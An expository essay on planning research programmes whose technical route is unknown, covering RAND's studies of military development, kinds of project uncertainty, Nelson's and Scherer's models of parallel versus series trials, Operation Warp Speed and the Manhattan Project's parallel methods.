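# Planning research toward a goal whose technical route is not yet known

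## The problem of planning when the route is unknown

Some research programmes begin with a clear goal and no known way of reaching it. The people who wanted an atomic bomb, a fusion reactor or a submarine-launched missile knew roughly what would count as success long before anyone could list the technical steps. They still had to decide what to build first, whom to hire and how much money to ask for. Burton Klein, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, compared building a bridge with developing a fighter aircraft in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962). Bridge builders have to make the best use of alternatives they already know, while fighter developers have to find good alternatives first. Bridge engineers study the site, the traffic and the stresses, and a good design rarely needs much change during construction.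 Fighter developers change what they are building as they learn more.

The most striking of Klein's roughly fifty case studies of military projects concerned six fighters. Each manufacturer had designed its airframe for a particular engine and mission, but four of the six aircraft ended up with a different engine and three with different electronics. Five airframes needed extensive modification, and three fighters came out of development as essentially different aeroplanes. Three had operational roles quite unlike the intended ones. Only one kept both its planned technology and role, and it was going to matter less than its sponsors had hoped, partly because a fighter begun for another purpose could already do the job about as well. In a wider group of 24 weapon systems begun after the Second World War, only three finished with the engine their planners had first chosen.

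Almost all the airborne radars of the period rested on principles that engineers understood well by 1945. Yet in ten of the dozen radar programmes that Klein's group examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. They spent this money on making equipment reliable and getting separate parts to work together.

Six terms recur in discussions of such projects, and fusion power supplies an example of each.

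- A *goal* is the result that a funder or laboratory wants, such as a power station that sells electricity from nuclear fusion.
- A *route* is the specific sequence of technical solutions that reaches the goal: for fusion, a particular magnet, fuel cycle and wall material that together make a working plant.
- A *milestone* is a result that planners name in advance and will accept as evidence of progress, such as a fusion reaction that gives off more energy than the heating put in.
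- A *stage gate* is a review at which a project must meet stated criteria to receive further funds, as when a funder pays for a pilot reactor only after a prototype magnet has held a stated field strength.
- A *roadmap* is a dated or ordered chart that links a goal to the advances people think it needs, for instance one that places magnet, wall and fuel tests ahead of a first power station.
- A *portfolio* is the set of approaches that one funder or laboratory supports toward one goal, such as two magnetic reactor designs and a laser design in the same budget.

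### Four kinds of uncertainty

Frederic Scherer, of a Harvard research project on weapons buying, disputed Klein's reading of the aircraft in the same volume, arguing that people had caused most of the departures from plan. Contractors made optimistic estimates to sell a programme, officers changed their minds in pursuit of performance, and money or decisions arrived late. If pressed, he would guess that technical difficulties both unforeseeable and unavoidable explained less than 30 percent of the overruns in time and cost. One fighter in his files had gone through four engines, but its planners had known from the start that it might use any of them. Klein answered that such things look foreseeable in retrospect. The fighter that the military had pushed hardest, with the largest initial funding, also needed the most extensive changes.

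Scherer's 30 percent was a guess and Klein's cases were not a random sample, so the exchange did not settle the proportions. It did distinguish two situations that call for different plans. Planners who know that an engine may not work out can arrange a backup in advance, but they can't do this for a problem nobody has thought of.

Arnoud De Meyer, Christoph Loch and Michael Pich later developed this distinction into four kinds of uncertainty. They studied 16 projects over five years, in areas including computers, drugs, airships and iron-ore processing, and published their results in 2002 as "Managing Project Uncertainty" in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They found that managers consistently failed to recognise that the four kinds differ and need different handling.

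*Variation* means that many small influences push costs and dates a little either way. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) gives the example of a shipyard building a cruise ship. The yard may have 2,000 people from 500 subcontractors on site at once, but everybody knows what a cruise ship consists of. The response to this kind of uncertainty is an ordinary schedule with buffers of time and money.

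With *foreseen uncertainty*, planners can identify what might affect a project but not whether it will happen. They usually respond with risk management, in which they list the possible events, rank them by probability and impact, and write a contingency plan for each. On a large earth-moving project at Ladera Ranch in Southern California, the team knew that the soil at any spot might be wet or of a difficult type. But each cut and fill affected the others, so the scenarios multiplied with the number of locations until there were too many to plan for, and the team dug and then dealt with what it found.

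*Unforeseen uncertainty*, called unforeseeable uncertainty in the later paper, comes from factors that nobody has yet identified, so no one can assign them a probability or make a contingency plan for them. De Meyer and colleagues offer two responses, learning and selectionism. Learning means revising the plan itself as results arrive, and selectionism means running several independent approaches and keeping the best. A team can often identify an area where it knows little, even if it can't say what will go wrong there.

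In *chaos* even the basic structure of the project is unsettled, and the goal may change along with the route. The 2006 paper has no heading for this, but one of its cases fits. Ihrpreis.de, a German internet company founded in 1999, began with consumer auctions, turned to software for industrial customers, and by 2001 had its best prospects in a flight-search engine for travel agents. One investor complained that he had paid for a sausage factory and was now hearing about fighter planes. The response to chaos is to redefine the project after each step, using what was learned, and to keep asking whether it should continue. Ihrpreis.de gave up in 2002 and returned half of its investors' money.

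Developing a fusion reactor is mostly a case of unforeseeable uncertainty, because the goal is roughly fixed but the route still has to be found.

### Why a critical-path schedule fails

The standard tool for scheduling a large project is the critical-path method. The planner lists every activity, estimates how long each will take, and records which must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent activities sets the earliest possible finishing date. Suppose a missile needs an engine (10 months) and a guidance set (14 months), which two teams can develop at the same time, followed by 6 months of joint testing. The longest chain runs through guidance and takes 20 months. A month's delay in guidance therefore delays the missile by a month, while the engine team has four months to spare.

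PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a closely related method that allows for uncertain durations. The planner gives an optimistic estimate *a*, a most likely estimate *m* and a pessimistic estimate *b* for each activity, and takes (a + 4m + b)/6 as the expected time. If the estimates for guidance are 10, 14 and 24 months, the expected time is 15 months.

Pich, Loch and De Meyer, in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (2002), showed formally what planning methods such as the critical-path method and PERT leave out. In their model, ω is the state of the world at the start, A is the network of activities, and M is the causal rule that turns the two into an end state, M(ω, A). The project's payoff Π depends on that end state and on the activities themselves, so the best plan is the network A that maximises Π(M(ω, A), A). The critical-path method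 solves a narrow version of this problem. It treats ω and M as known, makes a short duration the only payoff, and searches only among schedules for a predetermined list of activities. PERT lets the durations vary but keeps the list. A contingency plan is more flexible because it replaces the fixed network with a rule of the form "if this signal arrives, do that", but the team must still have thought of the signal in advance.

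All three start by assigning probabilities to a set of events that the team can anticipate. An event outside the set has no probability, and running the model forward only shifts probability among the events already in the set.

Suppose joint testing reveals that vibration from the engine wrecks the guidance set. The project now needs a redesign that is not in the network, so the date the planner computed was based on the longest path through the wrong network. More precise values of *a*, *m* and *b* would not have helped. A buffer would have helped only by luck, since the planner sized it to the scatter in the listed tasks.

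Something similar happened at Circored, a first-of-its-kind plant that used hot pressurised hydrogen to turn iron ore into briquettes. The American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German firm Lurgi Metallurgie began construction in 1997 with detailed lists of risks, their estimated impacts and countermeasures. The first phase of the start-up, in February 1999, went very well. Then one fault after another appeared, each just downstream of the last. According to De Meyer and colleagues, hardly any of the listed problems occurred, and most of the problems the team did face had not been listed. Each repair took days because the plant had to be cooled, cleared of explosive hydrogen and reheated. The project manager repeatedly had to report new surprises to the board, and after more than a year the team had lost its credibility and the project got new leaders. The plant ramped up successfully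 in March 2001, a technical success that competitors failed to match.

This is only one case, chosen to make a point. Lurgi had verified the process only in a laboratory-scale prototype, so a larger pilot plant might have exposed some of the faults sooner. Whether a fault counts as unforeseeable depends partly on which tests someone was willing to pay for. The same paper cites a study of 60 large engineering projects by Roger Miller and Donald Lessard, in which 45 percent met most of their objectives and 20 percent were abandoned, but these totals don't show how much of the failure was due to surprises and how much to bad management.

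### The RAND critique and the turn to phased control

Klein's colleagues at RAND had been drawing practical conclusions from such cases since the 1950s. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts that they criticised Air Force research as too centralised. They objected especially to systems analysis, which then meant trying to specify an entire weapon system before developing it. They also denied that avoiding duplication was always good.

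Klein's critique depended both on early estimates being bad and on developers being able to learn more without paying for the whole system. If a developer had to spend the full $100 million to learn anything about a $100 million system, he might as well act on his first best guess. Usually, though, he could learn in cheaper steps. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine, for perhaps $5 to $15 million, gave much better predictions than a design study alone, although serious trouble could still turn up after $150 million had been spent. By the time a developer had spent a third to a half of the total, it was usually fairly apparent which engines would be good. Klein's group also checked 35 forecasts of completion dates from eight missile programmes and found that the errors shrank fairly steadily as work went on, though in one programme the forecasts first got worse.

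This led to the advice to keep the specification loose at first, test rough hardware early, and try several approaches to the hardest problems. Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, formally modelled the last of these in 1959. Klein reported that the developers of almost all the outstanding programmes had worked this way. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because he identified the outstanding programmes after the fact and did not report how many loosely specified programmes failed. He also believed that requiring one exact combination of thrust and fuel economy produces a worse engine overall, but admitted that he could not prove it to a sceptic. Scherer agreed that basically new technical concepts call for flexibility, but he worried about the later work of fitting components together, when a bombing and navigation system might turn out to need 12 cubic feet in an airframe that has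 room for 9.

*Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) describes how project management moved away from the methods of the projects it claims as its founders. The managers of those projects, which include the wartime Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missiles, combined parallel trials with trial and error. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara's reforms at the US Department of Defense turned the field toward control. The department and NASA wrote this approach into their codes and practices, and the Project Management Institute, a professional body, made it the standard that a generation of managers learned. Under the resulting phased model, managers define the mission and the system clearly at the outset, then execute the work in phases with a gate between them. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a passage in which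 Lenfle and Loch describe experienced managers reacting with distaste when they hear how the bomb project was actually run. Parallel approaches dropped out of the project management literature in the late 1960s, and by Lenfle's account the scholars who later rediscovered them did not refer to RAND.

The Polaris programme shows how a planning method could spread without proof that it worked. Pryce (2011) recounts in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* that the US Navy's Special Projects Office, under Admiral William Raborn, developed and fielded a submarine-launched nuclear missile between 1955 and 1960. PERT came out of that office and became famous along with it. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, one member of a staff working for the Air Force recalls that they went to Washington for a tour to see whether they could use PERT themselves.

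The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argues in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT served as much to protect the office from outside interference as to manage the work. Elsewhere he writes that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, that the office cultivated the myth that it did, and that the method spread because anxious managers readily adopt nearly useless techniques. In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), he writes that "it mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", so long as certain people believed for a while that they did. On this account, the charts won funds and priority and kept the auditors away, which may be part of why detailed schedules remain popular where they predict badly.

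Control may still have been useful on Polaris. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2014), in *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects*, argue that Polaris and the Manhattan Project were quite different undertakings, and that Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process while Manhattan Project managers explored different solutions at once. If they are right, the mistake was to treat one way of working as the standard for every project.

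### What a plan still has to decide

Without a known route, a planner cannot write a full schedule but still has four decisions to make. One is how many approaches to pursue. A parallel strategy means working on two or more distinct approaches at the same time when success in any one would be enough, and a series strategy means starting the next only if the last disappoints. Parallel work saves time and hedges against failure. It also divides the best engineers among more approaches, and Scherer had seen project offices break down because they had more options than they could evaluate. De Meyer and colleagues conclude from a theoretical model that parallel trials reveal less when unidentified factors interact strongly with known ones, so a team may need to learn more before it can usefully compare approaches.

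The planner must also choose the order in which to test approaches. Klein compared development to solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly and efficiently. This comparison favours starting with tests that need few resources and can rule an approach out.

Planners also need intermediate results by which everyone can judge progress. In a routine project, these are finished pieces of work. For a novel project, De Meyer and colleagues recommend milestones based on what the team has learned. These are harder for a sponsor to judge, because the sponsor has to tell a real discovery from an excuse.

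The last decision is when to stop funding alternatives and commit to building one design. Scherer's data suggested that the right time depends on what the developer needs to know. Doubts about technical feasibility fell sharply early in development, but doubts about reliability, operating cost and military usefulness usually persisted until late. A developer who mainly needs to know whether a device can work at all can therefore commit much sooner than one who needs to know whether it will keep working in the field.

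## How many approaches to pursue at once

The right number of approaches depends on what each one costs, how likely it is to work and how much it matters to finish early. The usual definitions of parallel and series strategies come from Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969). Running several approaches hedges against failure and lets a manager choose later, with better information. In a passage that Lenfle quotes, Abernathy and Rosenbloom add that competition may spur the teams on and that the organisation may become competent in more technologies. They studied actual projects and simulated the decision, and concluded that managers could collect the cost figures needed for a sound choice and that ignoring those figures was expensive.

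The number of approaches tried has varied widely between projects. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, mentions that Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament. DuPont made 81 polyamides in 1934 on its way to nylon and took five of them further. The US military paid for two full-scale prototypes before choosing the one that became the F-22 fighter. Cost probably explains much of this variation, since testing a filament is far cheaper than building a prototype aircraft.

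### Nelson's fighter example

Richard Nelson published the standard worked example in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs that look equally good on paper. Building and flying a prototype of any one of them costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one can also become a working fighter, but it needs $100 million and 50 months. If at least one prototype is good, the air force finishes a good one and drops the rest. If all are poor, it picks one and finishes it.

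With *n* prototypes built at the same time, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. Every plan pays for the prototypes and at least $50 million to finish, plus another $50 million if all the prototypes are poor. Every plan also takes at least 40 months, plus another 30 in the bad case. So:

- expected cost in $ million = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ
- expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

| Prototypes at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
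| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is faster and less expensive overall than building one. The second costs $10 million but cuts the expected cost of finishing from $80 million to $68 million. Each prototype after that saves time but raises the total cost, and each month saved becomes more expensive. The third adds a net $2.8 million and saves 4.3 months, or about $0.65 million per month saved. The fourth costs about $2.2 million per month saved.

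Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to have its fighter a month sooner, which makes three the best number of parallel prototypes. Three remains best for any price between $0.65 million and $2.2 million, so the planner needs only a rough idea of what a month is worth. According to Lenfle, RAND's wider research similarly found that the value of additional trials fell quickly after three or four.

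The answer is much more sensitive to the price of a prototype. If each prototype cost $30 million, the second would add a net $18 million and save the same 7.2 months, so if a month saved is worth $1 million, the air force should build only one. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, therefore thought the case for parallel work was clearest when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system, the advance sought is large, and nobody can tell which alternative is best.

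### The option of trying one at a time

Nelson compared his parallel plans with a developer who builds one prototype and finishes it whether it is good or poor. Scherer objects that a patient developer would do something else, namely abandon a poor prototype and build another. Suppose the air force is willing to do this until it has built three, and then finishes the third whatever the tests show. It always pays for the first prototype, pays for the second with probability 0.6, and for the third with probability 0.36. Only with probability 0.216 does it end up finishing a poor design. The expected cost is:

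10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.24 × 50 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.144 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $80.4 million

This is cheaper than any of the parallel plans, but its expected time, weighted the same way, is 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once costs $7.6 million more and finishes 14.9 months sooner, so it is better than the series of three if each month saved is worth more than about $0.51 million. Allowing a fourth prototype in the series lowers its expected cost to $78.2 million and raises the break-even value of a month to about $0.59 million.

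At a meeting in the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Nelson's comparison of one prototype with two partly supports this claim, but only because it leaves out the cheap, slow plan. Nelson did not think parallel development was always right. Lenfle reports that he advised a developer with plenty of time to do more background research before starting development.

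The air force can also mix the two strategies by building two prototypes at once, then two more only if both disappoint. With Nelson's figures, this costs $83.7 million and takes 51.1 months. Compared with building two and accepting the result, it saves over $4 million and adds about a third of a month. If each month is valued at $1 million, the total is $134.8 million, which is also lower than the total for Nelson's three at once. This plan requires two further designs as promising as the first pair, and a sponsor who will pay for a second round after the first fails.

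### Larger benefits and longer odds

A fixed price for each month of delay is a shortcut. A developer who finishes late loses whatever the finished product would have yielded in the meantime, and Scherer builds this into the problem directly. The developer chooses the completion date T to maximise

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H

where v(t) is the benefit per unit of time once the product exists, r is the discount rate, H is the developer's time horizon and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T, which rises as T gets earlier. At the best date, the cost of finishing one month sooner just equals the discounted benefit of having the product for that month. Nelson's $1 million is the case in which the benefit is constant and nobody discounts the future. The more valuable the product, the more a developer should pay for speed, and so for parallel work.

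Scherer then calculated the best plans for a case that resembles the early screening of drugs. Each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in a fixed sum every year up to year 25. With $25,000 a year at stake and a discount rate of 6 percent, a developer who runs everything at once should run 108 trials, and will still fail about a third of the time. Other schedules give these results:

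| Periods over which trials are spread | Most trials the developer would run | Chance of success | Expected time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

Splitting the trials into two rounds raises expected profit substantially, because a success in the first round makes the second unnecessary. A third and fourth round add little. This calculation assumes that nobody learns from a failed trial. Such learning would make running trials in series more attractive, while the case for parallel trials is stronger if teams working at the same time can help each other. In an earlier calculation, where each trial had a 5 percent chance of success and the target was a 95 percent chance overall, Scherer found that the cheapest schedule starts small and grows, with 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 trials in successive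 periods. Modest departures from that pattern added little to the cost, and choosing the right total number of trials mattered much more than their exact timing.

Scherer concludes that, in general, a developer should run more approaches when success is worth more and when any single approach is less likely to work. But low odds justify more approaches only if the benefit would cover the cost of them all; otherwise they are a reason not to start. In Scherer's own figures, at a 1 percent chance of success per trial, no schedule made a profit until the benefit reached roughly $10,000 a year.

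In practice a few inventions earn most of the money, although the discussion so far has treated all successes as equally valuable. Scherer cites research in which the top tenth of inventions accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of all profits. He represented this with a dartboard of 100 cells, each holding a payoff drawn from a very skewed distribution. The average payoff was $7,032, but the best cell on each board averaged $334,532. Each throw costs money, lands at random, and earns nothing if it hits a cell that has already been hit.

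At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would hit the 22 or so cells worth more than that and stop. Scherer's players, throwing blind at the same price, did best on average with 50 throws, but luck had a lot to do with this result. His 20-throw games at that price returned about $12,000 a throw before costs, far above the average value of a cell, and he concedes that those throws were particularly lucky. The chance of hitting a new cell falls by 1 percent with each throw, so a calculation from the average payoff alone puts the best number of blind throws at about 16 when each costs $6,000. At $2,000 the best number is about 126, compared with 39 for a player with perfect aim. Not knowing where the big payoffs lie is therefore a good reason to make many more attempts when they are cheap, but a poor one when each costs nearly as much as the average result is worth.

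### Parallel trials against trial and error

In all these models, the developer learns what he needs to know from the test. In Nelson's model, for example, the air force flies a prototype and learns for certain whether the design is good. But when a project also faces factors that nobody has identified, a test may leave out one that will matter later.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) simulated this situation and compared selectionism, or parallel trials, with trial-and-error learning. It modeled problem solving as a local search on a rugged landscape, where each point is one combination of design choices and its height is the payoff. A team tries small changes to its current design and keeps those that raise the payoff. If the choices hardly affect one another, the landscape has a single peak and every team climbs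 it. If they interact a great deal, it has many peaks, and a team can get stuck on a low one.

Parallel teams help with complex problems because they start from different designs and arrive at different solutions. When the teams know all the relevant factors, the best number of parallel trials rises with complexity. Sommer and Loch found that unforeseeable uncertainty can reverse this. The performance teams measure during trials then differs from the performance they finally get, so comparing trials becomes less informative as complexity grows, and the best number of trials may fall. Where a team faced unforeseeable uncertainty and could not test in a realistic user environment, trial-and-error learning did better than selectionism, which means running several trials in parallel and choosing the best.

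In the earlier missile example, engine vibration wrecks the guidance set. Three teams comparing rival sets on a laboratory bench won't find the problem, and may pick the set most vulnerable to vibration. A single team that bolts a rough set to a running engine will find it and can redesign.

According to Lenfle's summary, Christoph Loch and his colleagues recommend parallel trials for very complex projects in which delay and learning are expensive compared with running more trials. They distinguish a "Darwinian" version, in which a company launches several products and lets the market choose, from an exploratory version, in which it picks a winner before full development. Launching all the products tests them more realistically than bench trials do, but a company can hardly afford this with power stations, as it can with websites.

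Sommer and Loch's result comes from a simulation, so it indicates the direction of an effect but not its size in a real project. It still weakens Nelson's case for parallel work where that case seemed strongest, on large technical advances under great uncertainty, because early tests are most likely to miss something in those projects.

### Approaches that fail together

Nelson's formula multiplies 0.6 by itself, which is correct only if the designs succeed or fail independently. Scherer warns that they may not be independent when one organisation launches all the trials and favours certain broad techniques.

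Suppose that half the time the fighter designs are either all good or all poor, perhaps because they all rely on the same new alloy, and that the other half they succeed or fail independently. Each design still has a 0.4 chance of being good. The chance that all three are poor rises from 0.216 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.216 = 0.408. Three prototypes now give a 59 percent chance of at least one good design, less than the 64 percent from two independent ones. The expected cost of building three rises to $100.4 million and the expected time to 52.2 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the expected totals are $152.6 million for three prototypes, $148.4 million for two and $148.0 million for one. The correlation between the designs has removed the advantage of parallel development.

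Correlation also means that one failure lowers the chance that the other approaches will succeed. After one poor prototype, the chance that the next is good falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A second prototype would then cost $10 million, save $10 million on average, and add 14 months, so the air force should stop testing and finish what it has. It can use this information only if it tests in series, because by the time it has built all three prototypes, the money is spent. The economist Martin Weitzman found an exact rule for the separate problem of what order to test approaches in when their cost and promise differ.

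Correlation between projects has just as strong an effect in large portfolios. Physics Forums' *A Calculation of probabilities assuming correlation between events* relays figures from a paper by Andrew Lo on 150 medical projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 7.5 whether or not the projects are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of at least three successes is 98 percent. It falls to 89 percent with a pairwise correlation of 10 percent, and to 56 percent with a correlation of 40 percent. The figures for correlated projects are better taken as a rough guide, because they depend on how one models the correlation and the forum's users had trouble reproducing them.

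*Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in synthetic portfolios of start-ups. Portfolios with the same expected number of very large successes can have very different chances of having none. Spreading investments across industries raises the chance of getting some minimum number of big successes, but lowers the chance of getting a great many together. A venture investor might accept more risk for a chance at many successes together, but someone who needs one working fusion reactor gains much less from them.

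### Operation Warp Speed

The wartime uranium and plutonium programmes were an early case of parallel work on a huge scale. A recent case of a deliberately varied portfolio is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme. The Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services announced it on 15 May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

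General Gustave Perna, chief operating officer of Operation Warp Speed, told the Senate that the team had sought two candidates on each of four platforms, which are general techniques for producing vaccines. Perna (2021) explains in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that any one platform might fail on safety, efficacy, manufacturing or timing. Candidates needed promising early data, a chance of entering large trials quickly, and a process that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The programme ended up with six candidates on three platforms. The table is based on *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

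| Platform | Candidates | Earlier licensed vaccine on the platform? | Position at the end of January 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messenger RNA (mRNA) | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | No | Both authorised for emergency use in December 2020 |
| Virus altered so that it cannot reproduce | Janssen, AstraZeneca | No | Both in phase 3, the large final trials |
| Purified protein with an immune booster | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Yes | Novavax in phase 3, Sanofi/GSK not yet |
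| Weakened virus that can still reproduce | None | n/a | n/a |

Spreading the candidates across platforms mattered because if a platform fails, every candidate on it fails too. Suppose each platform has a 70 percent chance of suiting the new virus, and each candidate on a suitable platform has a 60 percent chance of working. Six candidates on a single platform give a 70 percent chance of at least one vaccine, while two on each of three platforms give 93 percent. Even three candidates, one on each platform, give about 80 percent, which is better than six on a single platform.

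The first two authorised vaccines showed about 95 percent efficacy and arrived less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, considerably faster than any earlier vaccine. Janssen's vaccine followed in February 2021, and GAO (2021) still counted three authorised vaccines when it stopped updating its online tracker that August. The two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. Perna put the total value of the programme's contracts at more than $31 billion.

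The first two successful vaccines both used mRNA, so a government that had backed only that platform would have had the same vaccines in December. But in May nobody knew that mRNA would succeed first. It had never produced a licensed vaccine, and a cautious planner with money for one platform could easily have chosen purified protein, whose candidates were among the slower ones. This supports backing several platforms, but a single case can't show that six candidates was the right number.

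Warp Speed also saved time by overlapping the stages of each candidate's development. Vaccine makers normally work through the stages in order, partly because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth paying for. Under Warp Speed, they prepared large trials while still applying to start small ones, and began manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked. GAO found that all the companies still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small group of people before moving to large trials. The outcome doesn't show how much of the time saved came from overlapping the stages and how much came from having six candidates.

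The vaccine effort also departs from the strict definition of a parallel strategy, because it needed more than one success. Several working vaccines meant more doses, and Perna expected different platforms to suit different groups, such as children and older adults. In Scherer's terms, extra successes had value, which strengthens the case for working in parallel.

Some economists thought the governments of rich countries had invested too cautiously. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, argue that buyers should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while leaving companies some reward for speed. In Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), their co-author Alex Tabarrok recalls that they advised high-income countries to invest $100 billion or more in total and met "sticker shock" everywhere. By January 2021,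 he thought it obvious that governments should have spent more. This fits Scherer's rule that larger benefits justify more parallel work, since each month of a pandemic is very expensive.

The programme did much worse on quantity. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. The candidates were far from independent here. All six targeted the virus's spike protein, so no number of them could have protected the programme if that target had been wrong. The target turned out to be right, but the companies also relied on the same suppliers and the same small pool of specialists, and a seventh candidate would have had to compete for them too. According to GAO, one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for goods that had usually been ready to ship within a week, and the government listed critical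 supplies that all six candidates needed.

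## Approaches added, combined and dropped in the Manhattan Project

When Nelson argued for parallel development in 1959, his main historical example was the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Its leaders funded several approaches at once because they couldn't tell which would work, much as his model recommends. In the summer of 1944, however, they began using some of these rival approaches together, which the model doesn't allow for.

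### What the planners knew in 1942

By 1942 physicists had published the main facts about nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom and releases energy and more neutrons. A bomb needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction of fissions, and the two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers could separate it only by exploiting a very slight difference in weight. Plutonium was a new element that Glenn Seaborg had identified in 1941. A nuclear reactor ought to produce it, and chemists expected to extract it fairly easily, but they had only microscopic amounts to study, and nobody had yet built a working reactor.

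Colonel Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge of the project in September 1942. On 5 October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material needed for one bomb. According to his memoir, quoted by Lenfle, he expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent. They said they thought their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves could not sensibly decide how large a factory to build, and he compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests. The dates in a provisional construction programme from that summer had also turned out to be unrealistic, because research was not advanced enough for anyone to set even general design criteria.

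### Why they paid for several methods

Before Groves arrived, the main decisions were made by Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who headed its advisory committee. The expected cost rose quickly. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. At about the same time, Bush estimated the cost of the pilot-plant stage at $4 million or $5 million, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official report on the project. By May 1942, Scherer writes, there were five approaches to producing the fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the government's history, lists four approaches at that date. The difference probably comes from counting two kinds of reactor separately,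 since Acquisition Talk lists three uranium paths and two plutonium paths.

In a letter to Bush that spring, Conant argued for keeping all five methods. They looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another, so anyone who dropped two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He was concerned about losing time and was not predicting that most of the methods would fail. At $100 million each, an extra method that was certain to save six to twelve months would cost roughly $8 million to $17 million for each month saved. The saving was far from certain, so the real cost per month was higher. Conant and Bush may never have done this calculation, because Bush had asked for recommendations regardless of cost. On 23 May the committee responsible for uranium work could not pick a front-runner and recommended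 taking every method to pilot plants and production planning.

Uranium and plutonium also made a good pair because they were difficult for different reasons, so a setback with one would not necessarily affect the other. Scientists knew a fair amount about uranium-235 but found it very hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate, but they knew almost nothing about it.

Gosling's account of the individual methods suggests that Conant was right to distrust early rankings.

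| Method | 1940–41 | First half of 1942 | November–December 1942 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge | Many scientists' best hope, with much of the early money | Would need tens of thousands of machines | Cancelled after repeated breakdowns |
| Gaseous diffusion (through a porous barrier) | Promising but very costly; the British favourite | Loses priority because a suitable barrier seems so hard to make | Ranked below the two methods in the next rows in November, then first by a review committee |
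| Electromagnetic separation | Far too slow with existing machines | Bush tells President Roosevelt it may be a short cut | In the lead by autumn; reviewers then want only a small plant |
| Plutonium from a reactor | Dismissed by the British | New calculations revive it | Approved for a full-scale plant |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Considered briefly and rejected | Navy research continues separately | Not in the programme |

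Someone who backed only the leading method would have chosen the centrifuge in 1940, but the project cancelled it two years later. In mid-1941, they would have chosen gaseous diffusion on the basis of a British report, but that method did not begin production until January 1945. In the autumn of 1942, the committee considered backing only electromagnetic separation, until Conant talked it out of the idea. That method was still falling short in 1944. Scherer notes an older claim that the method behind the first bomb had initially seemed among the least promising. He points out that the claim specifies neither the method nor the date, and that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

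The project's leaders dropped approaches when they had a specific reason. In 1941 scientists identified seven ways of separating uranium isotopes, and the project eventually used three. The leaders cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts and production looked impractical in the near future. They were judging it against wartime deadlines, and other countries later made it work.

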